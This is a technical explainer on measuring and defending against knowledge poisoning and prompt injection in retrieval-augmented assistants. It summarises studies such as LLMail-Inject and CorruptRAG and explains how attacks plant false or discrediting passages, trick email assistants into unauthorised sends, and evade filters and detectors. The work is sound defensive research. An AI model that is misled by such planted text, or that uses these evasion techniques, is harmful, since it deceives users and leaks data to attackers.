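Some systems retrieve from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between two things, such as a film and the country where it was shot. In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) added false links to such a graph and recorded what happened at each stage. The links contain no instructions, so a successful attack means the model accepted a false claim.

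For each question, the attacker chose five plausible wrong answers and added up to 20 links leading to them. The researchers analysed retrieval and generation separately for two systems, RoG and SubgraphRAG, on two sets of questions. For more than 90% of the questions, the systems retrieved at least one false link. The attack failed more often at generation than at retrieval. On the harder set, SubgraphRAG used a retrieved false answer only about half the time. These systems can give several answers to one question, and when a response included a false answer, that answer usually made up a large part of it.

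Zhao and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main weakness, but their set-up made it easy for the attacker to get false links retrieved. They added the false links to small graphs of about 4,200 links each, which other researchers had already extracted around each question's subject, so the false links never competed with the rest of the database. The attacker also used the same specialised model that RoG uses for retrieval to help choose where to add links.

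The study also kept RoG's retrieved results the same and changed the model that wrote the answer, which amounts to a frozen-context test. The attack lowered a combined score for correct and complete answers by 36% to 46% on each of the six models, including 39% on GPT-4 and 41% on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing the generator made little difference once the false links were in the context, although all six models are now old.

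### Stage-by-stage scoring in LLMail-Inject

A public challenge run by Microsoft and academic researchers recorded the stages of an attack on an email assistant. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe the results. Participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send an unauthorised message, and 839 people made about 462,000 attempts over two phases. For each attempt, the organisers recorded five things:

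- whether the email reached the model
- whether it avoided the defences
- whether the model called the tool that sends email
- whether the outgoing message had the right address
- whether it had the right content

After each attempt, participants saw these results, which told them which stage had stopped them, but they didn't see the assistant's reply. The assistant was usually GPT-4o-mini or Phi-3, an open model.

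Of about 371,000 attempts in the first phase, 362,000 (98%) reached the model. But in two of the four levels, the user asked for a summary of recent emails, and the organisers always included the attacker's. In the other two, the email had to rank among the ten most relevant to a question, and participants knew the topic. All of the roughly 9,000 retrieval failures came from those two levels, so a meaningful exposure rate would count only the attempts made there.

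The organisers recorded what the model did even when a defence had flagged the email. This makes it possible to compare the emails that got past the defences with those that didn't:

| First phase | Undetected emails | Detected emails |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Model called the email tool | 7,200 (4%) | 34,000 (19%) |
| Right address | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Right address and content | 3,000 (1.7%) | 21,400 (11.7%) |

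Fewer than 1% of all attempts succeeded. Without the detectors, about 24,400 emails would have succeeded, roughly eight times as many as did. A log that stopped at the detector would have missed those cases, making the model look much more resistant than it was.

Emails that avoided detection were less likely to make the model act. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off, since wording that steers the model also tends to set off detectors. Participants also sent harmless emails to probe the defences, and these may explain some of the gap because they would pass the detectors and trigger nothing.

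Rates per attempt are hard to compare, because one team may send hundreds of drafts to a hard level and a single polished email to an easy one. The researchers therefore also counted the share of teams that eventually succeeded. In the fourth level, which also required stealing a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried with GPT-4o-mini beat a text classifier, 32% beat a language model acting as judge, and 17% beat all the defences together. The second phase used stronger defences but only the levels that skipped retrieval, and no attempt beat the full set on GPT-4o-mini. In a separate check for false alarms, a combination of detectors from both phases flagged 10% of a sample of ordinary business emails, which would be too many for most offices.

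After the challenge, the researchers replayed its emails on other models. GPT-4o called the email tool in 58% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47% and GPT-5 in 23%. The researchers also had a model write 500 new emails based on techniques from the challenge, and these worked in 18% of cases on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. Nobody refined the new emails after a failure, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

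The assistant in LLMail-Inject was a simulation with invented emails and a fixed user request at each level, so its rates don't describe a product in use. EchoLeak did work on a deployed product, but Ravia's account of it gives no rates. An operator can measure such rates by running test tickets through a copy of the live system and recording the same kind of results for each one. For the support assistant, the operator would record whether the retriever returned the ticket, whether the reranker kept it, whether a filter flagged it, whether the model acted on it and whether the action would have reached the attacker. The test copy has to let flagged tickets through after recording the flag, so that the operator can see what the model would have done with them.

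## Dividing responsibility between retrieval and the model

Logs from each stage show where a failed attack stopped, but not why one attack succeeds more often than another. Suppose a planted refund ticket misleads the support assistant on 30% of questions, and a rewritten version misleads it on 60%. The new wording may have caused the ticket to be retrieved for more questions, made it more convincing to the model, or both. The operator needs to know which before choosing a fix. A similar problem arises when a customer complains about a single wrong answer and nobody knows what caused it.

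### Two planted passages with the same false answer

In a May 2026 preprint, Korn compares two attacks in this way, using 921 questions from Natural Questions. For each question, Korn wrote two documents and tested them separately. Both supported the same false answer and differed only in how they presented it. One was a plain encyclopedia-style passage, with nothing added to help it rank. The other repeated the question and described the sources that give the correct answer as out of date.

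Korn kept only questions for which retrieval normally placed a genuine passage with the right answer in the top ten. The model therefore nearly always had good evidence alongside the false passage, which won't be true of every company's collection.

The discrediting passage follows CorruptRAG, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for an attacker who can plant only one text per question and must compete with genuine passages in the context. In the paper's tests on Natural Questions, the version that Korn used reached the top five for 98% of questions and succeeded on 85% to 95%, depending on which of four GPT models wrote the answer. A single PoisonedRAG text reached the top five for 99% but succeeded on only 52% to 69%. Both texts were almost always in the context, so nearly all of the difference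 in success must come from their content.

A CorruptRAG text contains no instruction to the model, so a successful attack counts as the model accepting a false claim. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that caught 95% of texts with an explicit instruction but only 10% of CorruptRAG texts.

### Four designs built on one model

Korn ran both attacks on four systems, all using GPT-5-mini:

- Simple RAG gives the model the top ten passages once.
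- The agentic design lets the model choose its own searches and search again if it wants to.
- The debate design gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies argue, and another call to the model writes the final answer.
- The recursive design collects every passage from the relevant Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600. The model writes code to search them and sends parts of the text to further model calls.

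The success rate depends on which questions count, and Korn reports it in four ways. These are the results for simple RAG:

| Questions counted | Plain false passage | Discrediting passage |
|---|---|---|
| All 921 | 32.8% | 83.0% |
| Planted passage reached the context | 52.1% | 83.0% |
| System answers correctly without an attack | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Both conditions hold | 49.3% | 81.9% |

The first row gives the attack success rate and the second gives the compliance rate. The discrediting passage reached the context for almost every question, so counting only exposed questions doesn't change its rate. The third row leaves out questions the system would have got wrong anyway, which makes it the fairest basis for comparing designs. The last row shows how often a passage in the context misleads a system that normally answers the question correctly.

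The next table compares the designs on questions that each one normally answers correctly. The last column covers all 921 questions and counts only answers that asserted something false.

| Design | Correct without an attack | Plain passage: success | Discrediting passage: success | Discrediting passage: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RAG | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% | 668 |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% | 270 |
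| Debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% | 14 |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 269 |

With the same model and the same planted passage, the success rate ranged from 24.4% to 81.9% across the designs. The recursive design had the lowest rate, but it also received far more text. One false passage among 2,600 may influence the answer less than one among ten, however the model processes them, and Korn's experiment can't separate that effect from the benefit of searching with code. Giving simple RAG the same passages would not separate them either, because about 90% of these contexts are too long for GPT-5-mini to process at once. The recursive design was also slow, taking a median of 80 seconds per question, compared with 6 for simple RAG and 11 for the agentic design.

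The debate design gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack. Korn's version differed from the original in several ways and did much worse, so its results are weak evidence about debate in general.

The success rates also include undecided responses, which the last column leaves out. Korn counted an attack as successful if the response contained the false answer and didn't settle on the correct one, so a response that offered both could count. With the debate design, the discrediting passage succeeded on 478 questions, but only 14 responses committed to a wrong answer, so at least 464 of the successes must have been undecided responses. The agentic and recursive designs gave almost the same number of wrong answers, 270 and 269, although their success rates on all questions were 45.9% and 27.0%. The attack didn't cause all of these wrong answers, since the recursive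 design got about 7% of questions wrong without it and the agentic design about 2%. The recursive design may still resist the attack better, but any advantage is much smaller than the difference in success rates.

Before testing the support assistant, a tester should decide whether telling a customer "ten or 30 days" counts as a success for the attacker.

### Splitting the gap between the two attacks

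On all 921 questions, the discrediting passage beat the plain one by 50.2 percentage points in simple RAG. Korn divides the gap with two formulas:

content effect = success rate of the discrediting passage − success rate of the plain passage, on questions where both reached the context

retrieval effect = total gap − content effect

The first formula compares the two passages when retrieval can't make a difference, and the second assigns the rest of the gap to retrieval. For simple RAG, the content effect is 32.2 points and the retrieval effect is 18.0. Content also accounts for most of the gap in the agentic and recursive designs. Korn concludes that defenders should concentrate on how the model handles the text it is given.

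That conclusion can be checked with the product of exposure and compliance. The calculation here uses Korn's published rates but doesn't appear in the preprint. The plain passage reached simple RAG's context for 61.5% of questions and succeeded on 52.1% of those. The discrediting passage reached it for about 100% and succeeded on 83.0%. The false answer also appeared in about 2% of cases when the plain passage was absent, which brings the plain passage's total to 32.8%:

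0.615 × 52.1% + 0.385 × 2% ≈ 32.8%

An attacker could turn the first attack into the second by improving the passage's ranking and changing its wording, in either order. If the attacker first makes the plain passage rank as well as the discrediting one, the success rate rises from 32.8% to 52.1%, a gain of 19 points from retrieval. Changing the wording then raises it to 83.0%, a gain of 31 points from content.

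Now suppose the attacker changes the wording first but the passage ranks no better than before. The success rate becomes

0.615 × 83.0% + 0.385 × 2% ≈ 51.8%

Content has now added 19 points, and better ranking adds the remaining 31.

| Order of the two changes | Retrieval | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure first | 19 points | 31 points |
| Content first | 31 points | 19 points |

Korn's formulas follow the first order. They give 32.2 points instead of 31 because the discrediting passage worked slightly more often, about 84% of the time, on questions that had also retrieved the plain passage. The preprint's 95% interval for the retrieval effect, 15.4 to 20.8 points, covers chance variation between questions but not the choice of order, which moves the estimate to 31.

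The two orders disagree about 12 points, which come from questions where the attack needs both changes. On these questions, the plain passage doesn't reach the context, and the model would reject it if it did. Better ranking alone would bring in a passage that the model rejects. Better wording alone would produce a persuasive passage that the model never reads. The success depends on both, so the data can't assign it to either one. Each order gives all 12 points to whichever change comes second:

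(100% − 61.5%) × (83.0% − 52.1%) ≈ 12 points

Averaging the two orders gives retrieval and content about 25 points each. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain fairly. It is a reasonable convention if someone needs a single figure, but it isn't evidence of a true split.

A defender facing the stronger attack, the discrediting passage, could repair retrieval or the model. A filter that cut the passage's exposure from 100% to 61.5% would lower the attack's success rate from 83.0% to about 52%. Training that made the model treat the passage like a plain one would also lower it to about 52%. Each repair alone would remove 31 points, but the two together would remove 50, not 62, because either repair would stop some of the same attacks. For simple RAG, Korn's results therefore give no reason to repair the model first.

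The same calculation for the other designs shows when the order matters:

| Design | Total gap | Korn's split: retrieval, content | Content changed first: retrieval, content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RAG | 50.2 | 18.0, 32.2 | 31.2, 19.0 |
| Agentic | 34.5 | 4.3, 30.2 | 16.8, 17.7 |
| Debate | 17.7 | 19.5, −1.8 | 18.5, −0.8 |
| Recursive | 8.4 | 0.2, 8.2 | 0.7, 7.7 |

The order makes almost no difference for the debate and recursive designs because only one rate changed much in each, leaving little joint effect to divide between retrieval and the model. The debate design's compliance rate was about the same for both passages, and the recursive design read nearly all the planted passages of either kind.

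For the agentic design, the preprint attributes roughly 88% of the gap to content, but calculating the split in the other order attributes only about half to content. Repairing the model still looks better for this design, because it would remove 29 points from the stronger attack, while repairing retrieval would remove 17. These figures are less certain because Korn recorded exposure after the agent's first search, and a later search could have found the passage.

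A tester who compares two versions of a planted ticket should report the exposure rate and compliance rate for each. Readers can then calculate whichever split between retrieval and the model suits their decision.

### Finding the cause of one bad answer

Suppose the support assistant tells a customer she has 10 days to return a kettle, when the company allows 30. The tester can't determine the cause of this answer from the rates in earlier tests, but can rerun it from the log.

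The first step is to read the context the model received. If nothing in it mentions ten days, a planted ticket probably didn't supply the figure. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that users also report wrong answers that come from the model's training. The figure might also come from the assistant's memory or from earlier in the conversation.

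Wording shared between a wrong answer and a ticket is a useful but unreliable clue to the answer's source, because an answer may come from a ticket without repeating its phrases. In Korn's tests, only 34% of simple RAG's wrong answers repeated any of three characteristic phrases from the discrediting passage, compared with 63% of the agentic design's.

Suppose the context does contain a ticket that gives the refund period as ten days. The tester replays the saved context in four versions, with the same model version and settings:

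1. Unchanged, to see how often the model repeats the wrong answer.
2. Without the suspect ticket, with the other passages in their original order.
3. With the suspect ticket as the only passage.
4. With a harmless ticket of the same length in place of the suspect one.

Each version needs several runs. If the model says ten days in all five unchanged runs and in none of the five without the ticket, a split that clear would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If it says ten days in only three of the five unchanged runs and still in none of the others, the split would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the tester should do more runs.

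The second version shows whether the answer depended on the ticket. *Prevented is Not Protected* uses the same test and does not replace the removed passage, because a new passage could itself change the answer. The test can miss a planted ticket if another ticket makes the same claim, since the model will still answer "ten days" when only one of them is removed. The tester should also remove every passage that supports the wrong answer, then restore them one at a time.

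The third version shows whether the ticket alone is enough to cause the wrong answer. Suppose the ticket says only that online orders count as clearance sales, while a genuine policy gives customers ten days to return clearance items. The model needs both passages to reach the wrong answer. Removing the ticket restores the correct answer, but the ticket alone doesn't produce "ten days".

*Prevented is Not Protected* built an attack of this kind and replayed each question with both pieces of evidence, with only the genuine one, with only the planted one, and with neither. The other retrieved passages stayed in place. The paper counted a case as a true combination only if the model gave the false answer with both pieces but not in any of the other three versions.

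The fourth version is the same harmless-ticket control used in a frozen-context test. It shows whether the ticket did harm by pushing out the passage with the refund rule. If the model also answers wrongly with the harmless ticket, the tester can put the missing passage back and run the question again.

| What the replays show | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No passage in the context supports ten days | The model, its memory or the earlier conversation | Ask again with no passages, then with no memory or earlier messages |
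| The unchanged context gives ten days only occasionally | The model's answers vary | Run every version more often before drawing a conclusion |
| Ten days persists without the ticket | Another passage or the model itself | Remove all supporting passages, then restore them one at a time |
| Ten days disappears without the ticket and returns with the ticket alone | The ticket is enough by itself | Find out who wrote it and why it ranked so high |
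| Ten days disappears without the ticket, but the ticket alone doesn't produce it | The ticket works together with another passage | Pair the ticket with each of the other passages |
| The answer is still wrong with a harmless ticket, but correct once the missing passage is back | The ticket pushed out the refund rule | Check which questions lose useful passages in this way |

If the ticket contains both an instruction and a false claim, the tester can use two more runs to tell whether the model followed the instruction or believed the claim. The first run keeps only the claim, and the second keeps only the instruction. If the model still says ten days with only the claim, it believed the claim.

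Replays can't show that somebody planted the ticket on purpose. An outdated handbook that gives ten days would produce the same results as an attacker's ticket, and Korn used the plain false passage partly to represent such honest mistakes. The tester has to find out who wrote the text and how it entered the collection.

The operator also can't decide from a single case whether to repair retrieval or the model. If the ticket alone caused the wrong answer, either keeping the ticket out of the context or using a model that rejected its claim would have prevented the error. The operator needs the exposure and compliance rates over many questions to see which repair would prevent more errors like this one.

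### What the log must contain

None of these replays will work if the system saved only the question and the answer. Stage-by-stage records like those of Yin and colleagues are enough to count failures, but a replay needs the text itself. For each answer, the log should contain:

- the user's question and the query that the retriever received
- the retriever's ranked list, with scores, continuing some way below the cut-off
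- the reranker's order and any passages that a filter removed
- the full input to the model, including the operator's directions, earlier messages and memories, with the start and end of each passage marked
- the answer and any actions the model took
- the model version and its settings
- each document's writer, date and route into the collection, with a copy of its text at that time

The logged list of ranked passages should continue below the cut-off so that the tester can see which passage a planted ticket displaced. The logs should also keep a copy of the retrieved text, because an attacker can edit or delete a web page after the attack. The operator should restrict access to these logs, since they will include customers' messages and any internal documents the assistant retrieved.

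### Tools that trace an answer to a passage

Testing passages by hand takes time, so researchers have built tools to automatically find those responsible for a wrong answer. RAGForensics, from Zhang and colleagues' traceback paper, starts with a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It runs the search for that question again and uses a language model to judge whether each retrieved text leads to the wrong answer. It sets aside the texts that do and repeats the search until it has enough harmless texts to fill the top results.

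*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents a second tool, RAGOrigin. RAGOrigin scores each text on how closely it matches the question, how closely its meaning relates to the answer, and how strongly it pushes a stand-in model towards the wrong answer. It then divides the texts into suspicious and harmless groups.

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) introduces RAGCharacter, which looks for the words in a passage that are responsible for a wrong answer. It works from the logged context, so it considers only text that the model received. It first finds the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer, blanks out the answer there and runs the model again. If the model still gives a planted answer, RAGCharacter blanks out whole passages, then sentences in the most influential passage, then shorter phrases. It tests at most five passages, five sentences and 12 phrases in each round.

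Cui and Liu measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of marked characters that belong to the planted text, with recall R, the share of planted characters that the tool marked:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Tools that mark whole passages score badly even when they pick the right one. If an attacker adds a false claim of 40 characters to a passage of 400, marking the whole passage gives a recall of 100% but a precision of only 10%, for an F1 score of 0.18. On Natural Questions, the original RAGForensics scored between 0.03 and 0.14. For a fairer comparison, Cui and Liu adapted three other methods to mark shorter pieces of text. The table gives the range of average scores over five attacks, using four open models.

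| Method | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| RAGCharacter | 0.85–0.98 | 0.77–0.95 |
| RAGOrigin, adapted | 0.38–0.82 | 0.38–0.70 |
| RAGForensics, adapted | 0.36–0.72 | 0.28–0.66 |
| Perplexity, adapted | 0.31–0.51 | 0.25–0.48 |

RAGCharacter's lead is large, but the scores don't directly measure whether it finds the cause. It produces one result by replaying the model and another by applying a fixed rule that looks first for the words of the wrong answer. The F1 score grades the second. Cui and Liu acknowledge that this approach may favour attacks that state the false answer outright. In the clearance-sale example, the planted ticket never mentions ten days, so RAGCharacter would probably start with the genuine clearance policy, find that blanking out "ten days" removes the wrong answer, and identify the policy as the cause.

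The tests also include only answers that match a planted one. On MS-MARCO, 25% to 48% of the time, five of the six models gave an answer that matched no planted answer, and RAGCharacter didn't try to trace those. The sixth, GPT-5-mini, declined to answer 88% to 97% of questions across the two datasets, so it gave few wrong answers to trace. An operator can use such a tool to choose which passage to test first, then confirm the result with the four replays.

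Deleting the passage responsible for a wrong answer may not correct the answer. RAGCharacter replays a saved context without repeating the search, so it can't show what would take the deleted ticket's place. If the customer filed five tickets and only one reached the top five results, deleting it may bring in another of that customer's tickets. RAGForensics repeats the search after removing suspicious texts, and a tester can do the same by deleting the ticket, re-indexing the collection and asking the question again.

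## Keeping planted documents out of the model's context

Once tests show that a planted refund ticket often reaches the context, the operator can try to lower its exposure rate. The operator can act when a customer writes the ticket, when software adds it to the collection, when the retriever ranks it, or just before the model reads it. A defence at any of these points can also remove useful documents, so a test has to measure that loss as well as the drop in exposure. For filters, *GuardRAG* reports the share of retrieved planted documents removed and the share of retrieved clean documents removed.

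### Before a document enters the collection

The company can limit who writes to the collection, for example by making tickets searchable only if they come from customers with a confirmed purchase. This keeps out casual outsiders, but it also excludes useful questions from people who haven't bought anything yet. An attacker can still buy something cheap, open several accounts, or write one ticket that covers many questions, but a ticket that covers more questions ranks less reliably. In tests by Qian, a document tuned for two related queries reached the top ten 76.3% of the time, compared with 58.4% for one tuned for five.

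A source record stores who wrote each document, when, and how it arrived. The company needs this record to limit the number of passages from one writer or to delete everything an attacker wrote, but the record doesn't block anything by itself. An attacker may try to make a document's source look more trustworthy by persuading an employee to save the text under the employee's name.

The company can also have someone approve each document before it becomes searchable. A reviewer can catch visible instructions and any claim she knows to be false. But review delays useful documents, so yesterday's fix for a broken kettle may be missing when a customer needs it. An attacker who controls a web page can also wait for approval and then edit the page, so each approval should cover only one version.

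Reviewers will miss text that only the model receives. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a web scan that confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages. Roughly 70% were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as HTML comments and metadata. Software that keeps only displayed text would remove those and leave the other 30%. It would also remove image descriptions written for blind readers, which may be the only text version of a chart. An attacker can respond by putting the instruction in the displayed text, where a reviewer has a chance of noticing it.

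### Adding more documents with the right answer

A planted document has less influence when it competes with many correct ones. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences, mostly with GPT-4o-mini reading five passages per question. They used five standard question-answering datasets and made two larger versions of each by adding texts that contain the correct answers. For each type of attack, they chose 100 questions that the system did not already answer in the attacker's favour.

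The table shows four of the attacks on Natural Questions. AS and AK are two versions of CorruptRAG, the attack that labels the correct sources as outdated.

| Attack | Success: original collection | Success: medium expansion | Success: large expansion | Planted share of context: original | Planted share: medium | Planted share: large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% | 96% | 48% | 19% |
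| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 14% | 0% | 86% | 7% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% | 95% | 40% | 17% |
| Instruction to refuse | 85% | 3% | 2% | 75% | 6% | 2% |

The planted shares come from the benchmark's F1 scores for retrieval. With five retrieved passages, scores this close to 1 are possible only if the attacker planted five texts per question. In that case, the F1 score equals the share of the context that was planted, not the exposure rate.

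The extra texts seem to have worked both by reducing the number of planted passages that reached the model and by placing several correct passages alongside those that did. In the original collection, the retriever had found only one correct text for most questions. In the medium expansion, PoisonedRAG's share of the context halved, but its success rate fell by more than four-fifths. When the researchers retrieved more passages from the expanded collections, more planted texts came in, but most attacks did not become more effective.

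The support company could state its 30-day refund rule on several help pages. This removes no documents, but the copies may push other useful passages out of the top five. Staff also have to update every copy when the rule changes, because an outdated one would be a false claim from a trusted source. An attacker can choose a subject the company barely covers, or write text that discredits the competing passages. CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded on 44% of questions in the large expansion of MS-MARCO.

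### Permissions and combined search

Permission-aware retrieval searches only the documents that the user may open. This prevents a file attached to one customer's ticket from reaching staff who don't handle that ticket. Mu and colleagues include access control among the defences that act on a system's input.

The software should check permissions before it ranks documents. If it ranks everything and then deletes the forbidden passages, an employee may receive two passages instead of five. Even when the check comes first, she may miss a useful document because nobody gave her access to it. An attacker can get past the check by sending the planted text directly to the victim or putting it where everyone can read it. The EchoLeak email would have passed because the employee was allowed to read her own mailbox.

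The company could also restrict sources by subject, so that refund questions search only official policy pages. This would keep planted tickets out of the context for those questions. But suppose 12 of 200 refund questions have answers only in old tickets, perhaps because staff once made an exception for a recalled kettle. The system could no longer answer those 12. An attacker could also still target repair advice, where tickets remain searchable.

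Combining keyword search with vector search makes it harder for a text to rank well by exploiting only one of them. A common way to merge the two ranked lists is to give each document a score of 1/(60 + rank) for each list it appears in and add the scores. A planted text that ranks first in the vector search but doesn't appear in the keyword list scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A genuine document ranked 60th in both lists scores 2/120, or 0.0167, and ranks above it.

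The same arithmetic can penalise a genuine refund page that uses "returns" when the customer writes "money back". The attacker can respond by adding words the question is likely to contain, which also helps in vector search. In tests by Sung and colleagues, four distinctive words were usually enough against a combined retriever.

Yin and colleagues compared keyword and vector search separately in their shopping assistant. On the 55 queries common to both sets of tests, only one of the seven attacks, CORE-Reason, did consistently better with one method. Its exposure was about 20 percentage points higher with vector search. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGuard* that keyword search stopped nearly all attacks but found the right document for only 7% of questions, compared with 26% for vector search. They do not consider keyword search a usable replacement, and they leave attacks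 designed for both methods to future work.

### Retrievers built to resist planted text

Kumar and colleagues also trained a retriever to rank false passages lower. Each training example contained a question, the genuine passage d⁺ and a second passage d⁻ that should rank below it. In 30% of the examples, d⁻ was a false rewrite of the genuine passage. In the rest, it was a clean passage picked at random from the collection. With s as the similarity score, the training reduced

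max(0, s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + 0.2)

This loss reaches zero only when the genuine passage scores at least 0.2 higher than the other. If the genuine passage scores 0.80 and the other scores 0.75, the loss is 0.15, and training pushes the two scores apart.

When 10% of the examples in the test collection were false rewrites, the attack success rate fell from 10.1% with ordinary training to 7.2% with the new training. At 5%, it rose from 6.1% to 9.1%. Each condition had between 33 and 190 questions that an attacker could target, so neither change represents more than about six questions. An attack counts as a success only if the false passage outranks the genuine one and misleads the model. The paper doesn't report exposure separately, so these results don't show that the training lowers it. The retriever found more of the right documents, but Kumar and colleagues warn that it may have partly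 memorised them during training.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) measures exposure, which it calls the attack success rate. An attack succeeds when the retriever returns at least one planted document. The paper tests two defences against four attacks, using four retrievers on Natural Questions and the finance collection FiQA. The attacks added words to documents unrelated to the question to get them retrieved. Both defences lowered average exposure for every attack.

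RAGPart splits each document into fragments and averages the vectors of different combinations of them. Suppose a document has five fragments, two containing the attacker's added words, and the software averages three at a time. There are ten possible combinations:

| Attacker's fragments in the combination | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 6 |
| Two | 3 |

RAGPart assumes that averaging dilutes a single such fragment, so only the three combinations that contain two of them would help the attacker. If one were enough to lift a combination into the top results, nine of the ten would help. RAGPart in effect runs a separate search for each combination and gives the model the documents that appear most often across the ten searches. The defence weakens if the attacker spreads the words across three of the five fragments, because seven of the ten combinations then contain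 at least two affected fragments.

RAGMask retrieves more documents than the model needs and hides a few words at a time in each. If hiding certain words makes a document's similarity to the question fall sharply, RAGMask removes those words and ranks the document again. An attacker can evade this by making the whole text relevant, so that its similarity to the question doesn't depend heavily on a few words.

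Both defences also lost some useful documents, RAGPart slightly more than RAGMask. RAGPart stores ten vectors per document in this example, while RAGMask runs the embedding model many more times for each question.

### A cap on passages from one source

After ranking, the software can limit how many passages from any one writer reach the model. A cap of one passage doesn't lower the exposure rate, because the attacker's highest-ranked passage still gets in. But it can roughly halve the attack's success rate, as the experiment by Zou and colleagues with one and five planted texts suggests. This benefit would appear in the compliance rate, so a tester who measured only exposure would miss it.

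A cap on passages per source does the most harm when an answer needs several passages from one source, such as a manual that explains a repair over four passages. The company can exempt its own manuals and policy pages, provided that outsiders can't edit them. An attacker can get around the cap by using several accounts or by writing a single, more persuasive text. In Korn's tests, a single discrediting passage among ten succeeded on 83% of questions.

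### Filters that compare passages

Another group of defences examines the passages after retrieval. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, distinguishes filters that look for disagreement between passages, those that look for unusual influence on the answer, and those that look for signs of manipulation in individual words. GRADA, for example, maps the similarities between retrieved passages and uses them to rank suspicious ones lower. A filter that favours agreement between passages could remove a correct passage because no other retrieved passage supports it, and an attacker can try to evade such a filter by planting several texts that support each other.

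The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes three defences that act mainly on what the model receives. One rewords the question, one removes passages with high perplexity, and one looks for vectors of unusual length. A fourth, TrustRAG, combines a filter with changes to how the model answers. The remaining three change only how the system uses the passages it has retrieved. These are the attack success rates on Natural Questions:

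| Attack | No defence | Rewording | Perplexity filter | Vector-length filter | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 62% | 60% | 61% | 5% |
| Instruction to give a false answer | 94% | 93% | 94% | 94% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 83% | 89% | 89% | 4% |
| Instruction to refuse | 85% | 88% | 85% | 85% | 1% |

Rewording and the two simple filters made almost no difference. Qian also found that lightweight filters were not enough against fluent planted text. Measurements by Pathmanathan and colleagues help explain why perplexity filters fail. On Natural Questions, clean documents had an average perplexity of 143, compared with 119 for documents that included the question and 74 for documents that a language model had paraphrased to rank well, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would remove clean documents first.

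TrustRAG did much better, although we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from its filter. The defence itself also probably made the system less accurate in one test from the same benchmark. On Natural Questions, the texts planted by the Phantom attack never reached the context even without a defence, and the system answered 99% of the questions correctly. With TrustRAG, accuracy fell to 82%.

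Rewording lowered accuracy on the same questions to 69%, and the benchmark counted 30% of the answers as successful attacks. The Phantom attack is meant to make the system refuse to answer. The rewording may have brought Phantom's texts into the context, or the system may have refused because the search no longer found the useful passages.

Kumar and colleagues also built a filter that resembles the replays used to trace a bad answer. The model answers once with all five passages and then once more with each passage left out. The suspicion score for passage i is

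Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty drops when the passage is left out. If leaving out the planted ticket gives sᵢ = 0.6 and ΔHᵢ = 0.4, the ticket scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The software removes the highest-scoring passage before the model writes its final answer.

No attack succeeded in the completed tests with this filter, but each context contained at most one planted passage. Like those replays, the filter can miss two planted tickets that make the same claim. It may also remove the only passage with the correct answer, because the answer would change without it. In one set of tests, the share of questions with the right document in the top five fell from 31.8% to 27.4%. The filter also requires the model to generate six answers per question instead of one.

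### Detectors that look for planted instructions

A detector is a model that reads a passage and labels it safe or suspicious. Yin and colleagues tested three ready-made detectors on their shopping assistant's product descriptions, then trained their own version of one, Prompt Guard 2. The training data came from 104 queries and included examples of all seven attacks.

The table shows F1 scores on equal numbers of attacked and clean descriptions. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of attacks caught. The end-to-end success rate is the average for keyword and vector search without a detector.

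| Attack | End-to-end success | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Fine-tuned Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 15% | 21% | 2% | 96% | 99% |
| TAP | 40% | 20% | 42% | 0% | 95% |
| CORE-Review | 47% | 11% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| CORE-Reason | 54% | 11% | 1% | 0% | 99% |

Prompt Guard 2 caught the obvious instruction, which seldom got through the pipeline anyway, but missed the three attacks that got through most often. All three ready-made detectors missed almost every product edited by the two CORE attacks. An operator who tested Prompt Guard 2 only on obvious instructions would have overestimated how well it detects attacks.

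The fine-tuned detector did well on all seven attacks, but the paper's claim that it "detects every attack" is too strong. Its F1 scores imply that it missed about 15% of the products edited by RAF and 6% of those edited by TAP. The test queries were new, but the detector had trained on all seven attacks. Two of the attacks use fixed templates, which a detector can learn to recognise, but an attacker could switch to a different template. A tester can estimate how much this matters by leaving one attack out of the training data and measuring how often the detector catches it.

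An instruction such as "Delete all previous output" is normal in a disk utility's manual but suspicious in a news article. Rai therefore trained a small detector to read the question and the retrieved text together. It caught 99.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of safe examples, but a single model had generated both the training and test data.

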